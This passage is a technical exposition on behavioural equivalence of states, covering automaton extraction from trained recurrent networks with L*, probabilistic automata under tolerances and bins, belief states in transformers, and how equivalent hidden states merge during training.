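The rows for 1 and 11 agree in the first column and differ in the second, so 11 joins the main part as a third state. Its extensions add no new rows, since 110 matches 11 and 111 matches $\varepsilon$. The new automaton is the three-state ring, and the teacher confirms it.

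The three different rows prove that the language has at least three classes, but only the teacher's confirmation shows that there are no more. The seven prefixes and two suffixes in the finished table are also the sets $P$ and $W$ from the W-method, so if we knew in advance that there were at most three classes, the table would prove the result without a teacher.

L* finds the minimal DFA for any regular language in time polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample. This guarantee depends on correct answers to the equivalence queries.

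### L* on trained networks

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy to answer, because the network classifies any string it reads. They approximated equivalence queries by comparing the proposed automaton with a second automaton made from regions of the network's state space.

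At first a single region covers the whole space. The program explores the network and the proposed automaton side by side. If they classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. Another conflict arises when two strings $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same region of the network but to different states of the automaton. The automaton is minimal, so some suffix $s$ distinguishes its two states. The program runs the network on $w_1s$ and $w_2s$. If the automaton is wrong on either string, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise $s$ also distinguishes the two hidden vectors, and the program splits the region between them. Every split and every state in the proposed automaton is therefore based on an observed difference in the network's outputs.

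The search can end too early, and Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) say in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* that an accepted automaton may still differ from the network. The program works out each region's transitions from one sample vector, and other vectors in the same region may behave differently. In practice, they split the space more aggressively at the start and gave the program a few extra strings to check. Without these precautions, when they tested LSTMs with hidden size 500 trained on languages whose minimal DFAs had ten states, the program accepted automata that averaged 1.7 states and agreed with the networks on only about 55% of strings.

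With the precautions, the method worked well on networks that had learned a small regular language. In the 2017 experiments, it recovered the right automaton for each of Tomita's seven languages in under two seconds. The later experiments covered 180 networks trained on 30 random automata with five or ten states. In every setting where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata agreed with them on all the sampled strings, including 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. By the sampling bound, 1,000 agreements imply with 95% confidence that the two disagree on fewer than 0.3% of strings of that length.

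Random sampling alone was also enough for Tomita's languages, taking about ten seconds each. According to Weiss and colleagues, Mayr and Yovine suggested this approach in 2018 and analysed it with bounds of the type derived above. Random sampling did much worse on balanced parentheses, the language of strings of parentheses and the letters a to z in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. This language is not regular, but automata can recognise it up to a fixed depth of nesting. In 400 seconds, random sampling reached depth 2 for one network and 3 for another, while the region-based search reached depth 8 for both.

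The shortest string with depth 2 is "(())". With 28 symbols, a random string of length four matches it about once in 615,000 tries, and the sampler drew at most 1,000 strings of each length. The sampler eventually found longer examples padded with letters, one after nearly four minutes. The region-based search found "(())" in under two seconds. It also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

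A network trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The 2,000 correct test answers put its error rate below 0.15% on strings like those in the test. Yet the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The search found this error in less than two seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. The error is consistent with the bound because the test strings came from a particular generator that may rarely or never produce strings like "25.net".

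When a network has not learned its language properly, L* keeps finding new states until time runs out. Weiss and colleagues trained some networks on languages with ten-state automata and stopped training before the networks had learned them well. For GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with hidden size 50, the proposed automata had 132 states on average after 50 seconds and 830 after 1,000 seconds, while agreement with the networks rose only from 86% to about 89%. The extra states are still solid evidence of distinct classes. Each state has its own row in the table, so these networks had at least 830 classes on average, even though the languages they were trained on need only ten.

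In later work, Marzouk proposed giving the learner access to a reference language model as well as the network, and derived bounds on how many samples the learner needs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to networks that output probabilities.

### Proof without trying any suffixes

Someone who can analyse the network's two maps can prove equivalence with a bisimulation, a relation whose related states have the same present output and stay related after reading the same symbol. In a finite automaton, the relation can be a short list. To prove that states 1 and 4 of the six-state counter are equivalent, we need only the pairs (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 0). Both states in each pair have the same output. Reading a 0 leaves each pair unchanged, while reading a 1 takes (1, 4) to (2, 5), (2, 5) to (3, 0), and (3, 0)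 to (4, 1), which is the first pair in reverse order. Testing all suffixes up to the bound of four symbols would take 31 runs from each state.

When there are infinitely many states, a formula can replace the list, as $p = p'$ did for states $(p,t)$ and $(p',t')$ of the original step-counting network. The same relation is not a bisimulation for the modified network, which outputs 0 once $t$ exceeds 10, because it relates $(1,10)$ and $(1,11)$, which output 1 and 0. Some related pairs are still equivalent, such as $(0,11)$ and $(0,12)$, from which the network outputs 0 forever. The relation that holds whenever both $t$ and $t'$ exceed 10 is a bisimulation that includes this pair. When a relation fails, deciding whether a given pair is equivalent still requires either a bisimulation that includes the pair or a suffix that distinguishes the two states.

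In a trained network, a natural choice for $R$ is "lies in the same region of the state space". We can use it if every vector in a region gives the same output and each symbol takes the whole region into a single region. Weiss and colleagues' program checks this for only one vector per region, so its acceptance is not a proof.

A one-neuron network shows what the full check involves. Its task is to remember whether it has read a 1. The state $h$ starts at 0 and the update is

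$$h_t = \sigma(3h_{t-1} - 1 + 3x_t),$$

where $\sigma$ again cuts off values below 0 and above 1. The output is 1 if $h \ge \tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. Let the low region be the numbers from 0 to $\tfrac13$ and the high region those from $\tfrac23$ to 1. On a 0, the whole low region moves to 0 and the whole high region moves to 1. On a 1, both move to 1. The output is constant on each region, so any two states in the same region are equivalent. The states 0 and 0.3, for instance, never lead to different outputs, while the tent network separates states less than a millionth apart.

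This proof also holds with rounding errors, because the update moves every state in the two regions to exactly 0 or 1, and an error of up to $\tfrac13$ at each step would still leave the result in the right region. For a network with hundreds of neurons, the hard part is finding suitable regions and proving where the update sends every vector in them.

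## Equivalence when outputs are probabilities

So far, most outputs have come from a small set, such as accept and reject, and two outputs either match or don't. A language model outputs a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next and one for stopping. We can treat the whole list as the output and leave the definition of behavioural equivalence unchanged, but two states whose behaviour looks the same to a reader will almost never give identical lists.

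Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* that exact equality is fragile, using a very small machine. A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) is a Moore machine whose output in each state is a probability distribution over the next symbol, including a stop symbol. Their example writes one $a$, then repeatedly either writes another or stops, each with probability 1/2. If we change these probabilities to $0.5-\varepsilon$ and $0.5+\varepsilon$, the new machine is inequivalent to the original for every positive $\varepsilon$. Two states of a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have to match on 50,000 probabilities after every suffix, and on real hardware even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

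### From the next symbol to the whole future

Write $M(u)$ for the distribution that a model gives after the prefix $u$, and $M(u)(a)$ for the probability of the symbol $a$. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for the model if $M(uw) = M(vw)$ for every suffix $w$. This compares only one next symbol at a time, but it also determines the probability of every longer continuation. The probability that the text after $u$ begins with $w = w_1 \dots w_n$ is the product

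$$P(w \mid u) = M(u)(w_1)\, M(uw_1)(w_2) \cdots M(uw_1\dots w_{n-1})(w_n).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are equivalent, every factor is the same for both, so the products are equal. Conversely, if $P(w \mid u) = P(w \mid v)$ for every $w$, we can recover the next-symbol probabilities by division:

$$M(uw)(a) = \frac{P(wa \mid u)}{P(w \mid u)}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for $v$, so the model gives each ordinary symbol the same probability after $uw$ and $vw$. The probability of stopping is also the same, because the probabilities sum to one. The division is undefined when $P(w \mid u)$ is zero, so *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) proves the result only for suffixes that can occur.

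It matters that $P(w \mid u)$ also counts texts that continue after $w$, because two automata can give every finished string the same probability and still behave differently. Mayr and colleagues describe such a pair. Both automata write $ab$ repeatedly and may stop after each round with probability 0.3. The first always writes $a$ with probability 0.1 and $b$ with probability 0.2, while the second swaps these probabilities after the first round. Each round contributes a factor of 0.02 in both automata, but after $ab$ the next $a$ has probability 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Comparing only finished strings can miss this difference because they account for only about 0.6% of the probability, and the rest belongs to strings that never end. If every run ended with probability 1, adding up the probabilities of the finished strings that begin with $w$ would give $P(w \mid u)$, so comparing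 finished strings would give the same result as comparing $P(w \mid u)$.

### Suffixes that cannot occur

Language models normally convert scores into probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero. Zeros appear when software restricts the output, for instance to the $k$ most likely tokens or to the tokens that a grammar allows. In one of Carrasco and colleagues' examples, an automaton begins with $a$ (probability 0.3) or $b$ (probability 0.7). It then stops at each step with probability 0.4 if it began with $a$ and 0.2 if it began with $b$, so every run eventually ends. If we keep only the two most likely symbols at each step, the 70% of runs that begin with $b$ never end, because after $b$ both letters are always more likely than stopping.

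A suffix of probability zero never appears in generated text, so a difference that appears only after such a suffix does not affect what the model writes. Carrasco and colleagues therefore compare two prefixes only after suffixes that can follow both. They also put all impossible prefixes in one class, as *Pattern Classification In Symbolic Streams via Semantic Annihilation of Information* (Chattopadhyay, Wen and Ray, 2010) had done in an earlier probabilistic version of Nerode's relation.

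If we ignore suffixes that have probability 0 after either prefix, and also treat close probabilities as equal, matching may not be transitive. Suppose $b$ has probability 0.05 after the prefixes $x$ and $z$ and probability 0 after $y$, and we count these values as the same. If $x$ and $z$ differ only after a $b$, they can both match $y$, which is never followed by a $b$, without matching each other. To prevent this, Carrasco and colleagues require matching distributions to give nonzero probability to exactly the same symbols.

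Whether to ignore impossible suffixes depends on who supplies the text. A user can type a token that the restricted model would never generate, and the network will still compute a distribution after it. These suffixes are therefore still valid tests for someone studying replies to typed text.

The alphabet also matters, because the same visible text can lead to states that are far from equivalent if it is cut into tokens differently. Carrasco and colleagues gave GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, the phrases "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", allowed only ten subjects to come next, and kept the two most likely. With one setting for how the software treats spaces when it cuts text into tokens, the top subject was medicine, at 57% for the man and 65% for the woman, while with the other setting it was art, at 72% and 80%.

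### Causal states and belief states

In computational mechanics, developed by James Crutchfield, Cosma Shalizi and others, a causal state is a class of pasts that give the same distribution over futures. This is the relation defined above, applied to the process that produces the data instead of to a network. Causal states are therefore the probabilistic counterpart of Myhill-Nerode classes. A network trained on the process may still give different predictions for two pasts in the same causal state.

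Even a simple process can have infinitely many. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it forever. One coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. After $k$ more heads than tails, an observer should believe that it is the first coin with probability

$$p_k = \frac{1.5^k}{1 + 1.5^k},$$

and should predict heads with probability $0.4 + 0.2\,p_k$. This is 0.5 for $k=0$, 0.52 for $k=1$ and 0.597 for $k=10$. Every value of $k$ gives a different prediction, so there are infinitely many causal states, although the only hidden fact is which of two coins is in use.

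A belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the hidden facts. Prefixes with the same belief state are equivalent for the process, since the belief state determines every later prediction. Equivalent prefixes can, however, have different belief states. If both coins were fair, for example, the predictions would be the same whichever coin the observer thought more likely.

When a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that arise can form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment with one such process, Mess3. The researchers recorded a trained transformer's residual-stream vectors for all inputs and looked for a linear projection that would recover the beliefs. A two-dimensional projection of the final vectors closely resembled the predicted fractal.

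The match is good evidence that the transformer keeps the information needed to tell the causal states apart. It is weaker evidence that prefixes with the same belief are equivalent for the network. A projection discards all other directions, and a residual-stream vector is only part of a transformer's state, so later outputs could depend on information the projection leaves out.

### Accepting small differences

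An obvious fix is to accept differences up to a threshold $t$. Weiss and colleagues did this in 2019 when they adapted L* to networks that output probabilities. Two prefixes match if, after every suffix, the model's probabilities for each next symbol differ by at most $t$.

Matching prefixes still match after we append the same symbol to both, by the same argument as for exact equality. But the relation is not transitive. With $t = 0.1$, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66. *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) therefore calls it a tolerance relation and reserves "congruence" for relations that are also transitive.

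A program that merges states needs groups that don't overlap, so it has to decide whether 0.58 belongs with 0.50 or with 0.66. Weiss and colleagues use a clustering method for this. The choice can affect the size of the resulting automaton, as Carrasco and colleagues show with three states in which the probability of another $a$ is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Reading an $a$ leads from the first state to the second and from the second to the third. With a tolerance of 0.15, the middle value can join either neighbour:

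- If 0.4 and 0.5 share a group, an $a$ leads their states to 0.5 and 0.6, which are in different groups. The two states have to be separated after all, and the automaton keeps three states.
- If 0.5 and 0.6 share a group, an $a$ keeps both states in that group, and the automaton has two.

Small differences at each step can also compound. Suppose each token of a continuation has probability 0.41 after one prefix and 0.49 after another. The two prefixes match at every step within a tolerance of 0.1, but a 20-token continuation is about 35 times as likely after the second prefix as after the first. Exact agreement on next-token probabilities at every step guarantees that whole continuations are equally likely, but agreement within a tolerance does not.

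### Bins and rankings

We can restore transitivity by sorting the distributions into classes before comparing them. Mayr and colleagues divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into $\kappa$ equal bins and count two distributions as the same if every symbol's probability falls in the same bin for both. We can also compare only the $r$ most likely tokens, with or without regard to their order. Each of these is an equivalence relation on distributions. Requiring it to hold after every suffix gives a congruence on prefixes, with a unique quotient.

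The drawback of binning is that its sharp boundaries can separate nearly equal probabilities. With ten bins, 0.399 and 0.401 fall on opposite sides of the boundary at 0.4. The table compares distributions over two tokens and lists only the probability of the first.

| First token's probability in each distribution | Within 0.1 | Same bins ($\kappa=10$) | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.58 | yes | yes | yes |
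| 0.399 and 0.401 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | yes | no | no |
| 0.51 and 0.99 | no | no | yes |

Using fewer bins can separate automata that are equivalent with more bins. With five bins, Mayr and colleagues' automaton is equivalent to its altered version for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.1, since all the changed probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. But with two bins, the automata differ for every positive $\varepsilon$, because the boundary is at exactly 0.5.

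When the vocabulary is large, equal-width bins also hide differences in most tokens' probabilities. With ten bins, nearly all of a 50,000-token vocabulary falls in the lowest one, because at most ten tokens can have a probability of 0.1 or more. A rare token could become a thousand times more likely and stay in the same bin.

### Learning an automaton up to an equivalence

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine generalise L* to any equivalence relation $E$ on distributions. The table's entries are distributions, and two rows count as equal if their corresponding entries are equivalent under $E$. As before, an extension with a new row becomes a new state. If two prefixes have equal rows, but appending some symbol $a$ to both gives entries in a column $s$ that are not equivalent, the algorithm adds $as$ as a new column, because this suffix distinguishes the prefixes.

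Each of these steps adds at least one distinct row, and so does each round in which the teacher returns a counterexample. There can't be more distinct rows than classes, so the algorithm stops if the model has finitely many classes. It then returns the unique quotient, whose states carry classes of distributions. Picking any distribution from each state's class turns this quotient into a working PDFA, and no smaller PDFA matches the model under $E$. As with the original L*, the guarantee holds only if the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly.

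This also gives a version of the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Carrasco and colleagues call a model regular under $E$ if it has finitely many classes, and recognisable if some PDFA gives an equivalent distribution after every prefix. They prove that, for every equivalence relation $E$, a model is regular if and only if it is recognisable.

QuaNT, the algorithm of Mayr and colleagues, replaces the table with a tree that stores a distinguishing suffix at each branching point. To classify a new prefix, it runs the model on the prefix followed by the first suffix, takes the branch that matches the resulting bins, and repeats this with the next suffix. If it reaches the end of a path, the prefix leads to a known state. If no branch matches, the prefix leads to a new one. QuaNT tests only the suffixes along one path, whereas a table fills in every column. On randomly generated automata, it was orders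 of magnitude faster than a clustering method similar to that of Weiss and colleagues.

In work on restricted generation, Carrasco and colleagues applied a variant of this method with 100 bins to GPT-2. When they allowed only single digits, they drew 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from the model and from the learned automaton, and statistical tests found no significant difference. They then allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens. The two sets of numbers still agreed when sorted into ten intervals, but tests with 20 intervals found clear differences, so a coarse comparison can miss differences that a finer one detects.

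### Why the theorem fails for tolerances

With a tolerance, the theorem's two properties, recognisability and regularity, are no longer equivalent. A model is recognisable up to a tolerance if some PDFA stays within the tolerance of it after every prefix. It is regular if we can sort all prefixes into finitely many groups so that any two members of a group match after every suffix, and appending the same symbol to both leads to a common group.

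Regularity still implies recognisability, because we can use the groups as states and give each the distribution of any of its members. Carrasco and colleagues prove that the converse is false. Their counterexample uses a single letter, $a$, and a tolerance of 0.15. The model gives probability 0.4 to another $a$ after certain numbers of $a$s that lie further and further apart (for example, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on), and 0.6 after all other numbers. A one-state automaton that always predicts 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.1, so the model is recognisable.

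The prefixes $a^3$ and $a^6$ cannot share a group. Three more $a$s bring the first to the special number 6, where the prediction is 0.4, and the second to 9, where it is 0.6. The difference of 0.2 exceeds the tolerance. The same argument works for any two special numbers, because the gap after the larger one is longer. Infinitely many prefixes therefore each need their own group, and the model is not regular. A learner that works by grouping matching prefixes can never arrive at the one-state automaton.

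The cause is that errors add up, and two predictions that are each within the tolerance of the automaton's output can differ from each other by more than the tolerance. This cannot happen with an equivalence relation, since two things equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other.

The two coins behave in the same way as the counterexample and look less contrived. Every prediction lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so one state that always predicts 0.5 is accurate to within 0.1. Yet if two prefixes differ by six or more in $k$, their excess of heads over tails, some suffix brings the excess to 3 for one and to −3 or lower for the other. The predictions are then 0.554 and at most 0.446, which are more than 0.1 apart. A group can therefore span at most six consecutive values of $k$, so infinitely many groups are needed.

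Bins avoid the failure of the theorem, but they don't always give a finite automaton. With three bins, all predictions for the coins fall between 1/3 and 2/3, so one state is enough. With ten bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates prefixes with more heads from prefixes with more tails. Suitable suffixes can then distinguish any two values of $k$, so there are again infinitely many classes. Comparing only the top token has the same problem, because the more likely face is the one that has come up more often, and no finite automaton can keep an unbounded count.

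To keep an automaton within some tolerance of the model, Carrasco and colleagues suggest using bins no wider than that tolerance. Seven bins, for example, guarantee an error of at most 0.15, but in their counterexample seven bins separate 0.4 from 0.6, so the algorithm would never finish. With three bins, the algorithm would find the one-state automaton, but the guaranteed error bound is only 1/3. Someone who tries several bin sizes may find a good small automaton, but then has to check its accuracy separately.

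### Limiting the tester

Another way to merge more states is to keep exact equality but allow fewer tests. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) does this for partially observable Markov decision processes, which are environments with a hidden state, a set of actions, and observations that depend randomly on the hidden state. Each test is a controller with a limited number of memory states. It chooses each action based on what it has observed, instead of feeding in a suffix fixed in advance. Two histories are equivalent if, for every controller in a chosen family, later observations have the same distribution after either history.

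For any fixed family of controllers, Nixon proves that merging equivalent histories gives a unique smallest model that preserves everything those controllers can observe. The proof assumes that the interaction ends at a fixed time and compares only histories of equal length. Under $k$-equivalence, merged states could diverge after the guaranteed number of symbols. That problem doesn't arise here because the interaction ends when the guarantee does.

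The result depends on seemingly minor details of the tester. In one of Nixon's examples, a controller with a single memory state cannot distinguish two histories by always choosing action A or always choosing action B, because the histories differ only when the actions are mixed. If it picks between A and B at random each time, a quarter of runs produce the observations U and X after one history, and U and Y after the other. A clock would also let the controller distinguish them, by choosing A first and B second.

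A deterministic tester with five memory states and no clock cannot open the combination lock described earlier. It sees only rejections, so it falls into a repeating pattern within five steps and never enters the irregular 30-bit code. The lock's starting state and its trap are therefore equivalent for testers of this kind. Merging them is safe only as long as every input comes from such a tester, because anyone who knows the code can still open the lock.

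Nixon's theorem does not cover language models directly, and the procedure in the paper takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the interaction. But the approach suits cases where we know who will use a system and for how long, and it doesn't require us to decide which probabilities are close enough to count as equal.

### Equivalent states in random automata

Researchers often test learning algorithms on randomly generated automata, as Mayr and colleagues did with QuaNT. In *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences*, Carrasco and Yovine (2026) asked how often such automata contain equivalent states. In their model, each of $n$ states has a random next state for every symbol and a random label from a finite list. The label determines the state's output and the symbols allowed next. As with restricted language models, only suffixes allowed from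 both states count as tests.

If every label allows at least three symbols and the labels are not all the same, the probability that any two states are equivalent tends to zero as $n$ grows. The first part of the proof follows Moore's refinement, using only the allowed symbols. If half of all pairs agree at the start, at most about an eighth still agree after one round, 0.2% after two and fewer than one in 100 million after three, as long as the paths from the two states don't meet.

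Such collisions do occur, so this estimate alone cannot rule out a few equivalent pairs. But equivalent states must form groups, and each allowed symbol must send all the states in a group to the same group or to a single state. Carrasco and Yovine show that the expected number of ways to form such groups, up to the size that remains after the early rounds, also tends to zero.

The result changes if some label allows only one symbol. Two states with that label are equivalent whenever the symbol leads them to the same next state, which happens by chance in about one in $n$ pairs. With 1,000 states, half of them carrying the label, we expect about 125 such pairs.

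Carrasco and Yovine see a problem with benchmarking learning algorithms on large random automata. These algorithms often need to recognise duplicate states to be correct and to stop, but large random automata with several allowed symbols almost never contain duplicates. Good results on them may therefore reveal little about how an algorithm handles a network that represents the same class in many different ways. Networks learn their transitions through training, so the theorem does not predict how many of their states are equivalent.

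## Equivalent states in trained recurrent networks

Van Rossem and Saxe found that many equivalent states in trained networks end up with practically the same hidden vector. They use this to explain how a network trained only on short strings can handle much longer ones. Training usually measures only the outputs, so there is no obvious reason for equivalent states to share a vector. Of the hand-built parity networks in the earlier sections, one uses three hidden vectors and another uses infinitely many, yet both give perfect outputs.

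### Learning parity from short strings

Their network had a single recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units. They trained it on every binary string of up to ten symbols, starting from small random weights. They used plain gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They added no penalty for complicated solutions. The error fell to zero on the training strings and on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

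They extracted an automaton after every pass through the data to see how this happened. At first its outputs were arbitrary and it had few states, because small weights keep all the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete binary tree with a separate state for each training string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every arrow led to an existing state, the error on longer strings fell suddenly, at all lengths at once.

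### Why two vectors merge

The explanation relies on the output map being continuous. Suppose two prefixes have nearby vectors and the same correct outputs, and the network already produces those outputs for the first prefix. Moving the second prefix's vector towards the first's also moves its output towards the correct one, so gradient descent can reduce the error by bringing the vectors together.

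Van Rossem and Saxe turned this into a model of two nearby vectors, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Let $N$ be the number of suffixes that follow these prefixes in the training data, and let $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$ be the correct outputs after the $i$-th suffix. The model ignores the network's architecture. It lets gradient descent move the two vectors freely, along with a smooth function for each suffix that turns a vector into an output. Because the vectors are close, each function can be replaced by a linear approximation, and the equations then have an exact solution. The squared distance between the vectors ends at

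$$D_\infty = \tfrac12 A + \sqrt{\tfrac14 A^2 + B^2}, \qquad A = D_0 - N r S_0, \qquad B^2 = N r T.$$

Here

- $D_0$ is the squared distance at the start;
- $S_0$ is the average squared difference between the two outputs at the start, divided by $D_0$, so it measures how strongly the outputs react to the difference between the vectors;
- $T$ is the average squared difference between the correct outputs;
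- $r$ is the speed at which the vectors learn, relative to the output functions.

If the correct outputs differ after any suffix in the data, $T$ is positive, so $D_\infty$ is positive and the vectors stay apart. If they agree after every suffix, $T = 0$ and the formula gives $D_\infty = A$ when $A$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In that case, the vectors merge when $D_0 < N r S_0$, which happens when they start close together and the outputs are sensitive to the remaining difference.

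The last step relates these quantities to the lengths of the strings. Let $G < 1$ be the average factor by which the recurrent map shrinks distances at the start of training, $m$ the length of the shorter prefix and $n$ the length of the shortest suffix. Each symbol of a prefix shrinks the distance between vectors once more, so $D_0$ is roughly proportional to $G^m$. Likewise, $S_0$ is roughly proportional to $G^n$. The condition for a merger becomes

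$$y^*_{1,i} = y^*_{2,i} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the architecture.

For two complete training strings, the shortest suffix is the empty one, so $n = 0$ and the right-hand side is $N/G^m$. Smaller initial weights make mergers easier by reducing $G$, and more data makes them easier by increasing $N$. A prefix of length $m$ has $2^{11-m}-1$ suffixes in these training data, so each extra symbol roughly halves $N$. With $G = 0.1$, an extra symbol still makes the right-hand side about five times larger, so longer prefixes merge more easily. If $G$ were above ½, they would merge less easily.

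This model does not explain the tree phase, because vectors with the same correct outputs can only move closer together in it. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore numerically solved a second version in which the two vectors can also drift together through the space. If they drift at different speeds, the distance between them grows before it shrinks. The speeds should differ most when the prefixes have very different lengths, because a longer prefix passes through the recurrent map more times, so a change in the weights affects its vector more. In the trained network, pairs with a large difference in length were indeed more likely to separate before merging.

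### How well the evidence fits

All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on every future output. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because two identical vectors give the same output after every suffix. A network that fits its training data therefore cannot have merged two strings whose correct outputs differ somewhere in those data, whatever caused the merging.

The other predictions are a better test. Mergers began only once the shorter prefix reached a certain length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, the networks fell into two groups with a sharp boundary between them. In one group, the automaton remained a complete tree and accuracy on 30 strings of length 100 was at chance, while in the other, enough states merged and accuracy was perfect. Every network in this comparison fitted its training data. The average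 distance between vectors grew throughout training, so the states did not merge only because all the vectors were shrinking towards one point.

The results were similar with a different nonlinearity, with a jump added to the output map, and on randomly generated tasks with one to seven states. The model assumes continuity, but merging still occurred with the jump, in a less regular way. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that it may be enough for outputs to move closer together on average when vectors do.

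Many equivalent states never merged. The 2,047 training strings form about a million pairs with the same parity, so if the count of mergers comes from a single network, only about a tenth of those pairs merged. The condition excludes short prefixes, and the states for some longer prefixes may never have come close enough to affect each other. The network can generalise even if some equivalent pairs stay separate, as long as enough merge for every transition to lead to an existing state. The final automaton behaved correctly but had far more than the two states it needed, and Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

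### Attention patterns in a transformer

Van Rossem and Saxe also trained a one-layer transformer to subtract numbers modulo 96. They found no clear merging in its hidden vectors. Its attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others, first became more varied and then merged, as the recurrent network's states had. The value vectors showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the key vectors did not show it.

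A transformer can give different outputs for two inputs with the same attention pattern, because the values being averaged can differ. The count of distinct patterns depended heavily on the distance threshold. A much larger or smaller threshold gave either a single state or the maximum number at every stage of training. Subtraction takes just two numbers, so this experiment could not show whether merging helps a transformer with longer inputs. Van Rossem and Saxe leave open how a transformer could build an algorithm from mergers.

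### When nearby vectors count as one state

For the parity network, van Rossem and Saxe counted two vectors as one state if the distance between them was below $\epsilon$, which they set at 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. Some tolerance is unavoidable because, even in their model, the distance between merging vectors shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero.

Treating nearby vectors as the same state does not quite define a set of states, because closeness is not transitive. When nearby vectors form a chain, the program has to merge the whole chain or choose where to cut it. Every choice gives the same set of states if the vectors form tight, widely separated groups.

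Small distances can also grow, as in the tent network, and this is a more serious problem. Suppose the recurrent map increased them by 1% with each symbol. Two vectors 0.01 apart would be 0.011 apart after ten symbols, which looks like a merger, but 1 apart after 463. Because such slow growth is easy to miss over a few symbols, the test on long strings is an important complement to the extraction. Over 10,000 symbols, growth of even 0.1% per symbol would multiply a distance by about 22,000. The parity network's success at that length is good evidence that it keeps small differences small, at least where they would affect its outputs.

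### Kolen's objection and the replies

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen objected that the early clustering methods ignore the definition of a state, under which two states are the same only if they are behaviourally equivalent.

Kolen's main example is a network with three neurons that runs without input and outputs A when its first neuron is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 states within 0.01 of one point. They all gave the same output at first, but after 17 steps some gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network's states occupy. The states in any cluster around the starting point, however small, would eventually give different outputs, so the extracted machine would look non-deterministic although the network is deterministic. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a non-deterministic system with few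 states from a deterministic one with many.

In another argument, Kolen considers a dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or the right. At a steady speed, the record consists of runs of "right" and runs of "left" whose lengths differ by at most one. The records from wheels of all speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise but a machine with one stack can. If the observer distinguishes three regions instead of two, one stack is not enough. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity belongs to the way of observing and not to the wheels. This is a more radical version of the earlier point that equivalence depends on which outputs we record.

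Some researchers responded by changing the networks. Kolen describes work by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), who replaced the smooth update with a step function, so that every state lies at a corner of a cube. Das and Mozer built the clustering into training. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of states and that the network's actual vector is one of them plus noise from inaccurate weights. Their system, DOLCE, is designed to recover the noise-free state. These designs make extraction safer, but they don't help someone who wants to understand an existing, ordinary network. Kolen accepts that the network's real dynamics may not matter to someone who only wants an automaton and will discard the network afterwards.

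Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that ordinary networks can become true finite automata if they are trained long enough, because they develop attractors, which draw nearby states together. The regions around these attractors can then serve as the automaton's states, as in the one-neuron network that remembers whether it has read a 1.

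So the objection applies to some networks but not others. For example, only some of Blair and Pollack's networks settled into small automata. We cannot determine which kind of network we have by clustering alone.

### Merging similar vectors

Later extraction methods combine distance with at least some information about outputs. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis sampled strings of length ten and built a tree with a state for each prefix, labelled with the network's output. They then merged two states if both accepted or both rejected and their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, usually with a cosine above 0.99.

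Agreement in output covers only the empty suffix, so the method relies on the angle between state vectors as a proxy for agreement on all other suffixes. Merrill and Tsilivis justify this by the tendency of trained neurons to saturate, meaning that their values come close to −1 or 1. If all 100 entries were exactly −1 or 1, two different vectors would have a cosine of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 would merge only identical vectors. For nearly saturated vectors, they prove that a strict enough threshold merges only those that round to the same vector of −1s and 1s. Such vectors represent the same state in an idealised network with infinitely large weights, but in the real network a small difference between them could still grow with further input.

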